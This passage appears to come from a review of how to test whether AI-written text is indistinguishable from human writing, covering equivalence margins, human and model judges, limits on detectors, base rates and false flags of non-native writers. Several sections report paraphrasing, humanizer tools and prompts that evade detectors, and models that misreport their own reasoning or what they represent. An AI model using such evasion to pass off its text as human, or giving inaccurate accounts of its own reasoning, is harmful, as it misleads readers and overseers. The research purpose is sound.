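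The answer depends heavily on which members researchers compare. Judges might distinguish two individual authors 90% of the time, and a margin based on that gap would pass almost any machine. If the machine is supposed to represent a group, comparing two groups is usually more appropriate. The measured gap is also uncertain. With 200 judgments, the 90% interval around an accuracy of 54% extends nearly six points each way, so measuring the gap carelessly could produce a very generous margin.

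A margin can also be based on the harm that a missed difference would do. Suppose an attacker can identify with certainty 10% of the people whose records an unlearned model was supposed to forget, but learns nothing about the rest. With equal numbers of forgotten and unseen records, the attacker would be right 55% of the time. This result is at the edge of a five-point margin around chance, even though the unlearning has failed completely for the people identified.

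If the developer decides that at most 1% of people may be recognisable in this way, the margin has to be half a percentage point. Showing equivalence would then take about 86,000 independent trials. When this is impractical, the developer can measure the harm more directly, for example by counting how many records an attacker can identify with high confidence. Average accuracy is a poor measure of harm that falls on a few people. It is also a poor measure when an observer can pool evidence from many items, because small differences then add up.

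A missed difference may do less damage with simulated students. A researcher trying out a tutoring program on them before testing it on real students can tolerate a d' of 0.3 more easily than one who plans to publish conclusions about how students learn. The same simulated students could reasonably pass for the first use and fail for the second.

### Are margins arbitrary?

Critics of equivalence testing can object that researchers who used to choose a sample size that suited them can now choose a margin that suits them instead. The AI studies give this objection some support. Qi and colleagues call their five-point margin "study-specific" and don't derive it from how people will use the benchmark. *BEAGLE* justifies its margin by calling a d' of 0.3 a negligible effect. It would have failed with Qi and colleagues' range of 45% to 55%, because the 90% interval for its raters' accuracy extends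 to 55.6%.

One reply is that a test without a stated margin still has an implicit one. The TOFU benchmark's p-value threshold, for example, allows a larger gap when there are fewer questions, and nobody chose or defended those limits.

Stating the margin also lets other people disagree with it. A reader who thinks a d' of 0.3 is too large can check whether the result would still pass with a stricter margin, whatever the researchers concluded. Reporting the smallest margin that would pass makes this easy, and readers can also work that margin out from a published interval.

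This doesn't remove the need for a decision when somebody has to approve or reject a system. It also doesn't stop researchers from looking at the interval and then finding reasons for a margin just wide enough to contain it. Publishing the margin and the reason for it before collecting any data makes this much harder.

As a further safeguard in drug testing, the regulator sets the same limits for every manufacturer. The range of 80% to 125% is partly a convention, but a company that wants to sell a generic drug has to produce an interval that fits within it. In the AI studies that used fixed margins, by contrast, the researchers chose the margins for judging their own systems.

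## Who has to be unable to tell the difference?

An equivalence test can show that one group of judges does little better than guessing. A different group might still easily tell the same texts apart, so a score at chance depends on the judges as well as the texts.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much judges can differ. They collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about eight short stories, and kept only correct answers so that nobody could spot a machine by its mistakes. Each of 3,824 people then saw one human answer and one machine answer and made a single judgment. Half had to pick the human answer, and half the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same tasks, each judging machine answers from its own version. The table gives each judge's d'.

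| Judge | Machine answers from | Picking the human answer | Picking the machine answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −1.11 | 0.79 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.01 | 2.09 |

Zhao and colleagues don't divide these values by √2, so a d' of 0.27 means about 55% correct. They also calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, using a handful of judgments per pair and a correction that caps d' at about 2.6. GPT-5's d' of 2.01 is therefore not far from the maximum, on the same pairs where people did barely better than chance.

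### What the text contains and what the judge uses

To find out why people did so badly, Zhao and colleagues measured 12 features of every answer, including its length, punctuation, typing errors and redundancy. They fitted one statistical model to predict from these features which answer in a pair was human. Its weights show which features are informative, and in which direction. They fitted a second model to predict from the same features which answer the judge would choose, and its weights show what the judge relied on. The similarity between the two sets of weights is 1 if the judge used the features exactly as they should be used, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the judge used them in exactly the opposite way.

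The first model correctly judged 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% of those with GPT-5's, so GPT-5's answers were closer to people's but still easy to tell apart from them. When GPT-5 picked the human answer, the similarity was 0.92, compared with only 0.35 for people doing the same task. People still treated length as a sign of a machine, although GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, did not write longer answers than people did. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which were now better clues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned their habits from older chatbots. Frequent chatbot users relied less on length and did better, but only when they had to pick the machine's answer.

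Even if the 12 features had predicted nothing, another feature might still have identified GPT-5's answers. The 92.5% also applies only to GPT-5's ordinary answers, since nobody had told it to write like a person.

Live conversation produced an even wider gap in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. 786 people worked on tasks in online groups of three without knowing that some teammates were AI agents. When asked afterwards to tell AI teammates from human ones, they had a d' of 0.12 (interval −0.01 to 0.26). A classifier that used features of the same chats picked out the AI in 95.3% of the 149 groups with one AI and two people, where guessing would give 33%. Because individual scores clustered around zero, the paper concludes that people were uniformly poor at detecting the AI. But each participant judged only two teammates, far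 too few to distinguish skill from luck, so the study can't rule out a minority who could detect it.

### How GPT-4 came to be wrong

GPT-4 scored well below chance when it had to pick the human answer, although it relied heavily on length, the most informative feature. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked for the machine's answer or the human's, and the longer answer was usually the machine's. The similarity between the weights it gave to features and the correct weights was 0.57 when it was asked for the machine's answer and −0.76 when it was asked for the human's.

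GPT-4's choices depended strongly on a real difference between the sources, but averaging its d' over the two tasks gives −0.16, which looks like the score of a judge with almost no ability. Testing a judge with both versions of the question and reporting the results separately reveals this kind of error.

Asking a judge for its reasons is less reliable. GPT-5 usually named features that influenced its choices, but it often got the direction of the influence wrong. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of a machine, when greater detail actually made it more likely to choose "person".

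### Models that represent the difference and misreport it

Laubrock tested how well human and AI texts could be told apart using six open-weight language models' internal activations and their answers. On German textbook summaries, probes trained on the activations separated the two with a median d' of 3.70, almost the highest value that the number of texts allowed. The models' own answers about the same summaries were far worse. The best post-trained model (one that its developer had turned from a raw text predictor into an assistant) had a d' of 0.68, and most were at or below zero.

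The information had reached the models, but they failed when turning it into an answer. Post-training made this failure worse on average, lowering d' by 0.34 (interval 0.11 to 0.56). This does not show that the models knew the answer and withheld it. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes, so the activations may simply preserve the wording of the text.

Part of the failure is easy to correct. When Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages. Training one model on about 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round.

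Larger models also failed to recognise their own writing. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged German chat messages they had written in the style of students. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude at most 14%. Judged by these answers, the messages would pass easily. But ranking all the messages by Claude's stated confidence gave an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, and people in a separate experiment reached 0.82. Self-recognition evidently depends on the task, since GPT-5 easily recognised its own answers in Zhao and colleagues' study, where it saw pairs and the answers were not imitations of anyone.

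### What makes a person an expert judge

Most studies of human judges recruit members of the public. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no reliable ability to distinguish human writing from that of six language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who could distinguish human writing from AI writing.

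Russell and colleagues first paid five freelancers to read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o under the same headlines. One reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right. The other four, who seldom or never used language models for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, a d' of only 0.12. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the best reader's. On the same 60 articles, the five experts flagged an average of 93% of the AI articles and 3–4% of the human ones, a d' of about 3.2.

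Russell and colleagues chose the new recruits for their background, so the recruits' success is good evidence that this kind of experience matters, but five people can't show how common the skill is. The experts went on to read 240 more articles, some by other models and some that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only 1 of all 300 articles.

Individual experts were less dependable than the panel. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, then 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was told to avoid the clues the experts looked for. This expert had come to rely on informal language as a sign of human writing. An imitation that passed with this expert as the judge would have failed with the panel.

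Other kinds of expertise seem to help much less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In the study of AI teammates, people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were not reliably better at spotting the AI. But Loth and colleagues found that people who reported expertise in the subject judged more accurately, so the evidence on subject knowledge is mixed.

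Judges can also improve during a test. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts each. They told half the participants after each pair whether they had been right, and this group became significantly more accurate. Participants who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. A result from untrained judges may therefore not hold for the same people after a few minutes of practice.

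### People and models looking at the same faces

Machine judges vary at least as much as human ones, and they change faster. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on the same portraits, a mix of real photographs and AI versions of them. People in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time, and people in their sixties 65.9%. The models' accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%.

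In June 2026, the best of 14 models scored 87.1%, about the same as young adults. About four weeks later, Kim and colleagues tested five new models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, with a d' of 3.13 compared with roughly 2.4 for people in their twenties. A claim that no AI model could beat young adults at this task would have been out of date within a month, even though the images had not changed.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest d', 3.41, and identified every AI portrait. It also labeled 23% of the real photographs AI-generated, which reduced its accuracy to 88.6%, the same as a typical person in their twenties. Its real-or-AI verdicts alone would therefore be much less useful than its d' suggests.

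The prompt matters too. Kim and colleagues gave each model four labelled example images, then repeated the test with different examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the images, partly because of the new examples and partly because of random variation between runs. The observer in such a test is therefore a particular model with a particular prompt.

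### Five possible standards

An indistinguishability test could require any of five kinds of observer to fail.

| Who must be unable to tell | A purpose it suits | What could overturn a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | Estimating how many people a machine would fool | People learning new clues |
| An expert | Work that experienced readers will check | A better expert, or more practice |
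| The best available classifier | Replacing real data with imitations | A new classifier |
| Any efficient algorithm | Cryptography | A faster algorithm |
| Any observer at all | A permanent guarantee | Nothing |

Imitation tests usually use average people as judges. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, for instance, was measured with students and online workers who chatted for up to five minutes. This standard is reasonable for studying fraud, since the victims will mostly be ordinary people in a hurry, but it is a poor one when a single skilled reader could expose the imitation to everyone else.

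Passing against the best classifier doesn't guarantee passing against people. Russell and colleagues' human panel caught all 30 articles written by o1-pro to evade detection. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 27 or 29 depending on its settings, and the open-source detector Binoculars caught 2. Binoculars also flagged none of the human articles, so a researcher who used only that detector might have concluded that o1-pro's articles were indistinguishable from human ones.

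Which detector is "best available" also depends on the material. On Laubrock's chat messages, a detector that other researchers had trained on English text had an AUROC of 0.57. A classifier that counted words, trained on other messages from the same collection, reached about 0.89. Researchers who want to use this standard should train classifiers on their own material as well as try existing ones.

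Mitropolsky and colleagues make the choice of judge part of the definition. The judge in their basic test is a copy of the imitated agent, but in their Universal Turing Test it can be any third agent. A claim that A passes as B must therefore name the judge D that A fooled.

The basic test had 2,160 trials with nine language models. Further trials varied how long the judge could talk. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more. The small model Ministral 8B almost never caught Gemini, however long they talked. Gemini's imitation of Claude succeeded every time if Gemini could first ask a real copy of Claude even one question. A result therefore depends on how much contact the judge and the imitator had, as well as on which models they were.

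The cryptographic standard covers every algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, including those that nobody has written yet. Suppose a secret key divides all possible texts into two halves that look alike, and a machine writes exactly as people do except that it only produces texts from one half. Someone with the key could classify single texts with 75% accuracy, because any text from the other half must be human. If the key is well designed, no efficient algorithm without it can do noticeably better than guessing, even after studying millions of labelled examples. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible key and find the right one.

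Cryptographers can justify such a claim by showing that any algorithm that told the sources apart would also solve a problem mathematicians believe is hard. There is no such argument for ordinary writing by language models, and the success of simple word counts suggests the claim would be false for current models.

### Why nobody can certify the last standard

A test that allows any observer can be passed only if the total variation distance between the two sources is close to zero, because that distance limits how well any observer can tell them apart. Testers would have to estimate the distance from samples.

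*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of samples this takes when a source has n possible outcomes. The easier task, deciding whether a source exactly matches a known distribution or differs from it by at least a fixed amount, takes on the order of √n samples. For example, if all outcomes should be equally likely, a tester can count how often the same outcome turns up twice, because any unevenness produces extra repeats.

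Requiring an imitator to match exactly is too strict, so a useful test has to accept small differences. The tester must then decide whether the difference is below one limit or above another, such as twice the first. Counting repeats no longer works, because a single outcome that is slightly too common can produce as many repeats as a large difference spread over all the outcomes. The tester has to estimate the size of the difference, which for n outcomes takes on the order of n/log n samples, a number that grows almost in proportion to n. Ignoring constant factors, a million outcomes would require about 72,000 samples instead of 1,000.

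Texts have far more than a million possible outcomes. If a text is 100 words long and the writer has only two plausible choices for each word, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁰. Testing whether two distributions over these texts match exactly would take around 10¹⁵ samples if the tester knew the probability of every human text. Nobody knows those probabilities, and when both distributions are unknown, the test takes about n^(2/3) samples for n possible texts, or about 10²⁰. Testing whether the distributions are close, rather than identical, would take about 10²⁸.

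These figures are for the worst case, in which the difference could be anywhere. Testers need far fewer samples if they assume that the difference appears in certain features, but then they certify only that those features match. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for estimates of how well treatments work. Experiments can refute a claim that the bias in such estimates stays within given limits, but no test can confirm the claim without further assumptions, for example that the bias varies smoothly across kinds of patient. Without such an assumption, a narrow spike of bias could always lie between the patients in the experiment.

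However many observers fail to tell two sources apart, another might reliably beat chance and so prove that the sources differ. Anyone who claims a pass on an indistinguishability test therefore has to specify which observers failed. They should also report the conditions, including any training or feedback the observers had, how many items they saw at once and how long they could ask questions. For machine judges, they need to give the model version and the prompt. In Russell and colleagues' first round, four freelancers who rarely wrote with language models did little better than chance at spotting GPT-4o's articles. But the five experts could reliably tell the two kinds apart in the same 60 articles, so the broader claim that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from human ones was false.

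## How should a text detector be judged as imitation improves?

A school or journal that buys an AI-text detector wants a score far above chance, so its pass mark is a minimum. It might ask a detector to catch 90% of machine-written texts while flagging no more than 1% of human ones. Whether any detector can do this depends on how much the two kinds of writing differ. If machines come to write more like people, a reasonable pass mark may become impossible to meet within a year.

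### The ceiling on every detector

The widest gap that any observer can achieve between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) is the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. So for every detector

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine texts is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

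Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the matching limit on AUROC. On a plot of TPR against FPR, the best curve that the first limit allows starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees and reaches 1 when FPR is 1 − TV. The only area above it is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

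If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. A detector can meet a pass mark of 0.9 only if TV is at least about 0.55.

Detectors can reach these limits only if human and machine texts differ in certain ways. Suppose people and a machine draw nine-tenths of their texts from the same pool, and the remaining tenth of each are texts the other never writes. A detector could flag all the machine-only texts and one in 90 of the shared ones, catching 11% of machine texts and wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. If the same TV instead comes from two equally wide bell curves, d' is 0.25, AUROC is 0.57, and the detector catches only 2% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. When a detector misses a fixed pass mark, its score alone therefore doesn't show whether the detector is poor or the mark is beyond any detector.

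### Adding up evidence from several texts

The ceiling applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that an investigator often has more than one, such as hundreds of posts from one social media account. If the posts are independent and the two sources differ at all, the TV between collections rises towards 1 as the collections grow. In their formula, the number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples the number needed.

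In the bell-curve model, adding up the evidence from n independent texts multiplies the distance between the centres of the curves by n, but their standard deviation by only √n. The d' for the whole collection is therefore √n times the d' for one text. The table starts from a d' of 0.3, which is close to chance.

| Texts | Pooled d' | AUROC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
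| 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 0.999 | 97% |

Given a hundred texts, a nearly useless detector becomes a good one, but with an AUROC of 0.98 it still misses a quarter of the machine accounts at this false positive rate.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real texts. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The bell-curve model predicts only 0.81, so pairing the texts may have changed something besides the amount of evidence.

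The weak point of the argument is independence. Some people's writing always looks a little more machine-like than other people's, and a machine with a fixed prompt has habits too. If a share ρ of the variation in the evidence comes from such lasting differences between writers, then

pooled d' = d' × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a ρ of 0.1, a hundred texts give a d' of 0.91 instead of 3, and an AUROC of 0.74. An unlimited number would raise the AUROC only to 0.75. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent sentences, but they assume that a text's topics are independent of one another, whereas a personal style runs through all of them.

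This matters most to an innocent writer whose style happens to resemble a machine's. Each new essay pushes the score further toward "machine", so pooling strengthens the false result. Pooling also works badly when an account mixes human and machine posts, because the human posts dilute the evidence of machine writing. A teacher with a single suspicious essay may have no other essays to pool with it.

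### Have human and machine writing converged?

Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced language models would lower TV. They tested this on an artificial language with sequences of three tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For GPT-2, they replaced every token with one of five group labels to estimate the probabilities. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which developers train to be helpful as well as to predict text. That extra training may well make their prose less like ordinary human writing.

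Measuring detectors' performance is a better check. The first limit implies that TV is at least TPR − FPR, so one good detector is enough to show that the two sources are far apart, at least for the kinds of text tested.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages by four language models. With a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's. The total variation distance (TV) between the human passages and each model's was therefore about 0.97 or more. An older open-source detector built on the RoBERTa language model had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.78 on the same passages. Since Pangram could separate them, these low scores were due to the detector's weakness and not to the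 similarity of the texts.

The newest results agree. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked general-purpose language models who wrote each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer, but the comparison is not good publicity for Pangram, since a general-purpose model matched it.

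The judges have improved quickly. On a fixed sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 55% accuracy at telling whether a person or a machine wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. Most of the documents were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but on 200 stories that appeared after the training cut-offs, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction.

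Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, compared with 0.01% of the trusted human texts. Desai and colleagues can't say how many of these flags were mistakes, because nobody can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote a news article in 2026. Researchers can be most confident that old texts are human, but a detector's false positive rate on old texts may not hold for new ones.

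### A detector can go out of date while the difference remains

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language model versions from three companies rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

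Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%. By the reversed limit, the typical version's TV from the human abstracts was about 0.99. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually worked on a new one, but they failed badly on two. They caught 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from that of their predecessors.

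In both cases, the detectors failed because they had been trained on the machine's old style, not because imitation had become undetectable. Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4. A good score therefore needs to come with a list of the model versions tested, including both old and new ones.

Pangram showed the same weakness. Version 3.3.2, its default in September 2026, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, but Nakajima and Mizuno's own detector, trained on Muse-Glimmer, caught 97.4% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

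People can also disguise machine text on purpose. Sadasivan and colleagues had one model repeatedly paraphrase another's output, which reduced the AUROC of one type of detector from 0.965 to 0.252. At 0.252, the detector usually ranked the paraphrases as more human than the human texts, so its scores still separated the two, but in the wrong order.

Commercial "humanizer" programs now offer a similar service, with mixed results. Jabarian and Imas ran their machine passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones, while GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed about half or more in most genres. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts were still detectable after humanizing.

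### What counts as machine-written?

A detector's error rates also depend on which texts its tester counts as AI-written. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 2013–2015 abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which were written before people edited abstracts with chatbots. After a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct for a journal that forbids such editing, so Pangram is the better detector there, but for a journal that allows it they are false accusations and Pangram is the worse one.

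Desai and colleagues count a human text as machine prose once a language model has revised it, however lightly. In the lightest edits they tested, half of the texts had at most about 2% of their words changed. They left Pangram out of that part of the comparison because it labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing.

Some detectors also give a middle verdict, and users have to decide how to treat it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when only GPTZero's "AI" label counted. When "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted, false positives were about ten times as common.

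### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a school has settled on a definition and knows both error rates. It still has to work out how likely a flagged essay is to be machine-written, which is called the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR/FPR

A flag from Schnell's imaginary detector, which has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, multiplies the odds that an essay is machine-written by 19. If 1% of essays are machine-written, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to 19:99, which is a probability of 16%. The table shows the share of flags that are correct at this and lower false positive rates, with the true positive rate still at 95%.

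| False positive rate | 1% machine-written | 10% machine-written | 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Most benchmarks contain roughly as many machine texts as human ones, or give the two kinds equal weight. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but the share of flags that are correct on such a benchmark belongs in the last column, whereas a school where cheating is rare belongs in the first.

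Plain accuracy also misleads when one class is much larger than the other. If 1% of essays are machine-written, calling every essay human is 99% accurate. Schnell's detector is 95% accurate, so it looks worse than no detector, even though a flag from it multiplies the odds that an essay is machine-written by 19. Accuracy should be compared with the share of the larger class, which is 50% only when the classes are equal. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of machine and human texts that a detector gets right, is 50% at chance for any base rate.

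Small tests can't show that a detector meets the very low false positive rates required in the first column. If a detector flags none of n human texts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, because a detector with that rate would have only a 5% chance of flagging none. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models. The upper limit is therefore 1.5%, and at that rate, with a base rate of 1%, only 40% of flags would be right. In Desai and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts, which puts the limit at 0.03%. At that rate and the same base rate, about 97% of flags would be right.

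In one case with a high base rate, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. That was 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. Their test of Pangram on human abstracts puts an upper limit of 0.11% on its false positive rate, so it should have flagged only about one submission even if people had written them all. Most of the 178 flags were therefore probably right about the use of AI, provided that a rate measured on old abstracts holds for new position papers.

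### Why "98% AI" is not a probability of guilt

Schnell points out that when a detector displays "98% AI", the number could be the result of this calculation, but it could equally be a transformed score, a ranking against some reference collection or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-written.

Jabarian and Imas's results show how little such scores can resemble probabilities. The RoBERTa detector gave 90% of the human passages a score of 0.9 or more. For Pangram, the cut-off that best separated human from machine passages was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score that was strong evidence of machine writing in a review was no evidence of it in a novel.

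Even a genuine probability depends on the base rate its developers assumed. Suppose a detector is tested on a collection in which half the texts are machine-written, and 98% of the texts it scores at 98% are machine-written. That score then favours machine authorship by 49 to 1. In a class where 1% of essays are machine-written, the odds for an essay with the same score become 49 to 99, so the probability that it is machine-written is 33%.

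A text's resemblance to machine writing is not enough to establish a student's guilt. Schnell distinguishes four claims: that a text resembles machine writing, that a machine produced it, that a particular student used the machine, and that doing so broke the rules. A detector can help with the first two. The teacher needs other evidence for the last two, such as drafts, notes or a conversation in which the student explains the argument.

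### Capping false accusations

Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a text. Jabarian and Imas started with the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR for each detector. This weights a percentage point of missed machine texts and a percentage point of false accusations equally, which few schools would accept.

They therefore propose a policy cap. The school chooses the largest false positive rate it will tolerate, adjusts every detector's threshold to meet it, and compares how many machine texts each one misses. This makes the detectors comparable even though their scores use different scales. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram caught nearly all machine passages while staying within the limit. GPTZero and a third commercial detector, OriginalityAI, did much better when the cap was 1%. RoBERTa missed most machine passages under every cap.

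Their strictest cap on the false-flag rate was 0.01%, which is too low to verify with 1,992 human passages. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-flag rate could be as high as 0.15%. Confirming a rate of at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts with no false flags.

A cap on false positives has to apply to the whole procedure, including any combination of detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno ran their 23 detectors side by side and flagged an abstract if any of them did. Each detector flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. With their thresholds set as a group, the 23 detectors flagged a similarly small share of human abstracts and missed only a sixth of the rewrites.

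The risk of a false flag also accumulates for an individual student. If a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. With a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 0.4%.

A school can instead start from the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that an essay is machine-written, accusing the student is worthwhile only when p times the cost of a missed case exceeds 1 − p times the cost of a false accusation. This means that

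p > cost of false accusation/(cost of false accusation + cost of missed case)

If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a missed case, an accusation is justified only when p, the probability that the text is machine-written, exceeds 99%. If 10% of texts are machine-written and the detector catches 97% of them, flagged texts meet this standard on average only if the false positive rate is below about 0.11%.

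As cheating becomes more common, a school that minimises the total harm from errors will lower its threshold, because more of its flags are right. Honest students are then more likely to be wrongly flagged because of what their classmates are doing. A cap on the false positive rate keeps their risk the same however common cheating is, but it misses more cases. The cap seems fairer for accusations against individuals. Minimising total harm suits decisions such as removing spam reviews, where a mistake does little harm to any one person.

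### Which writers get flagged?

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays on average, but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

The cause appeared to be perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Several early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language often choose common words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the second-language essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) also describes the reverse experiment, in which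 simplifying the American essays made detectors flag more of them.

The study also shows why agreement between detectors can be weak evidence. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about three essays at most.

The 61.3% figure describes the detectors of 2023. According to a comparison published by Pangram, GPTZero now reports a false positive rate of 1.1% on the same essays, with another 6.6% labelled as possible AI content. Pangram reports no false positives for its own detector, but zero out of 91 essays is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The companies produced these figures themselves, and the essays have been public for years, so developers could have adjusted their detectors to these essays. On a larger set of essays of at least 300 words, the same comparison gives Turnitin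 a false positive rate of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native ones. Schnell cites another counterexample, in which researchers built detectors for graduate admissions exam essays and found no bias against non-native writers.

Other detectors still do badly. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. At the default settings, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on how predictable each word is. These rates show what happens when a user runs a detector without adjusting it. They don't measure how well the detector can separate human from machine text, because a detector that flags everything may only have a badly placed threshold.

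Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version, which kept the author and content the same. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The detectors evidently responded to style as well as origin, and they differed in which style they were more likely to flag.

Some detectors still perform differently across groups of writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen systems in which essays by English learners were flagged more often, but suggests that part of any gap may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes. A rigid template and a formal tone can make anyone's text look machine-written. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, found the clearest disparities for dialect and informal English.

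In Chambers and Kelley (2026), *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When every post was 300 words long, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, the detector is obsolete, and the forum someone posts in is only a rough indicator of whether they are autistic.

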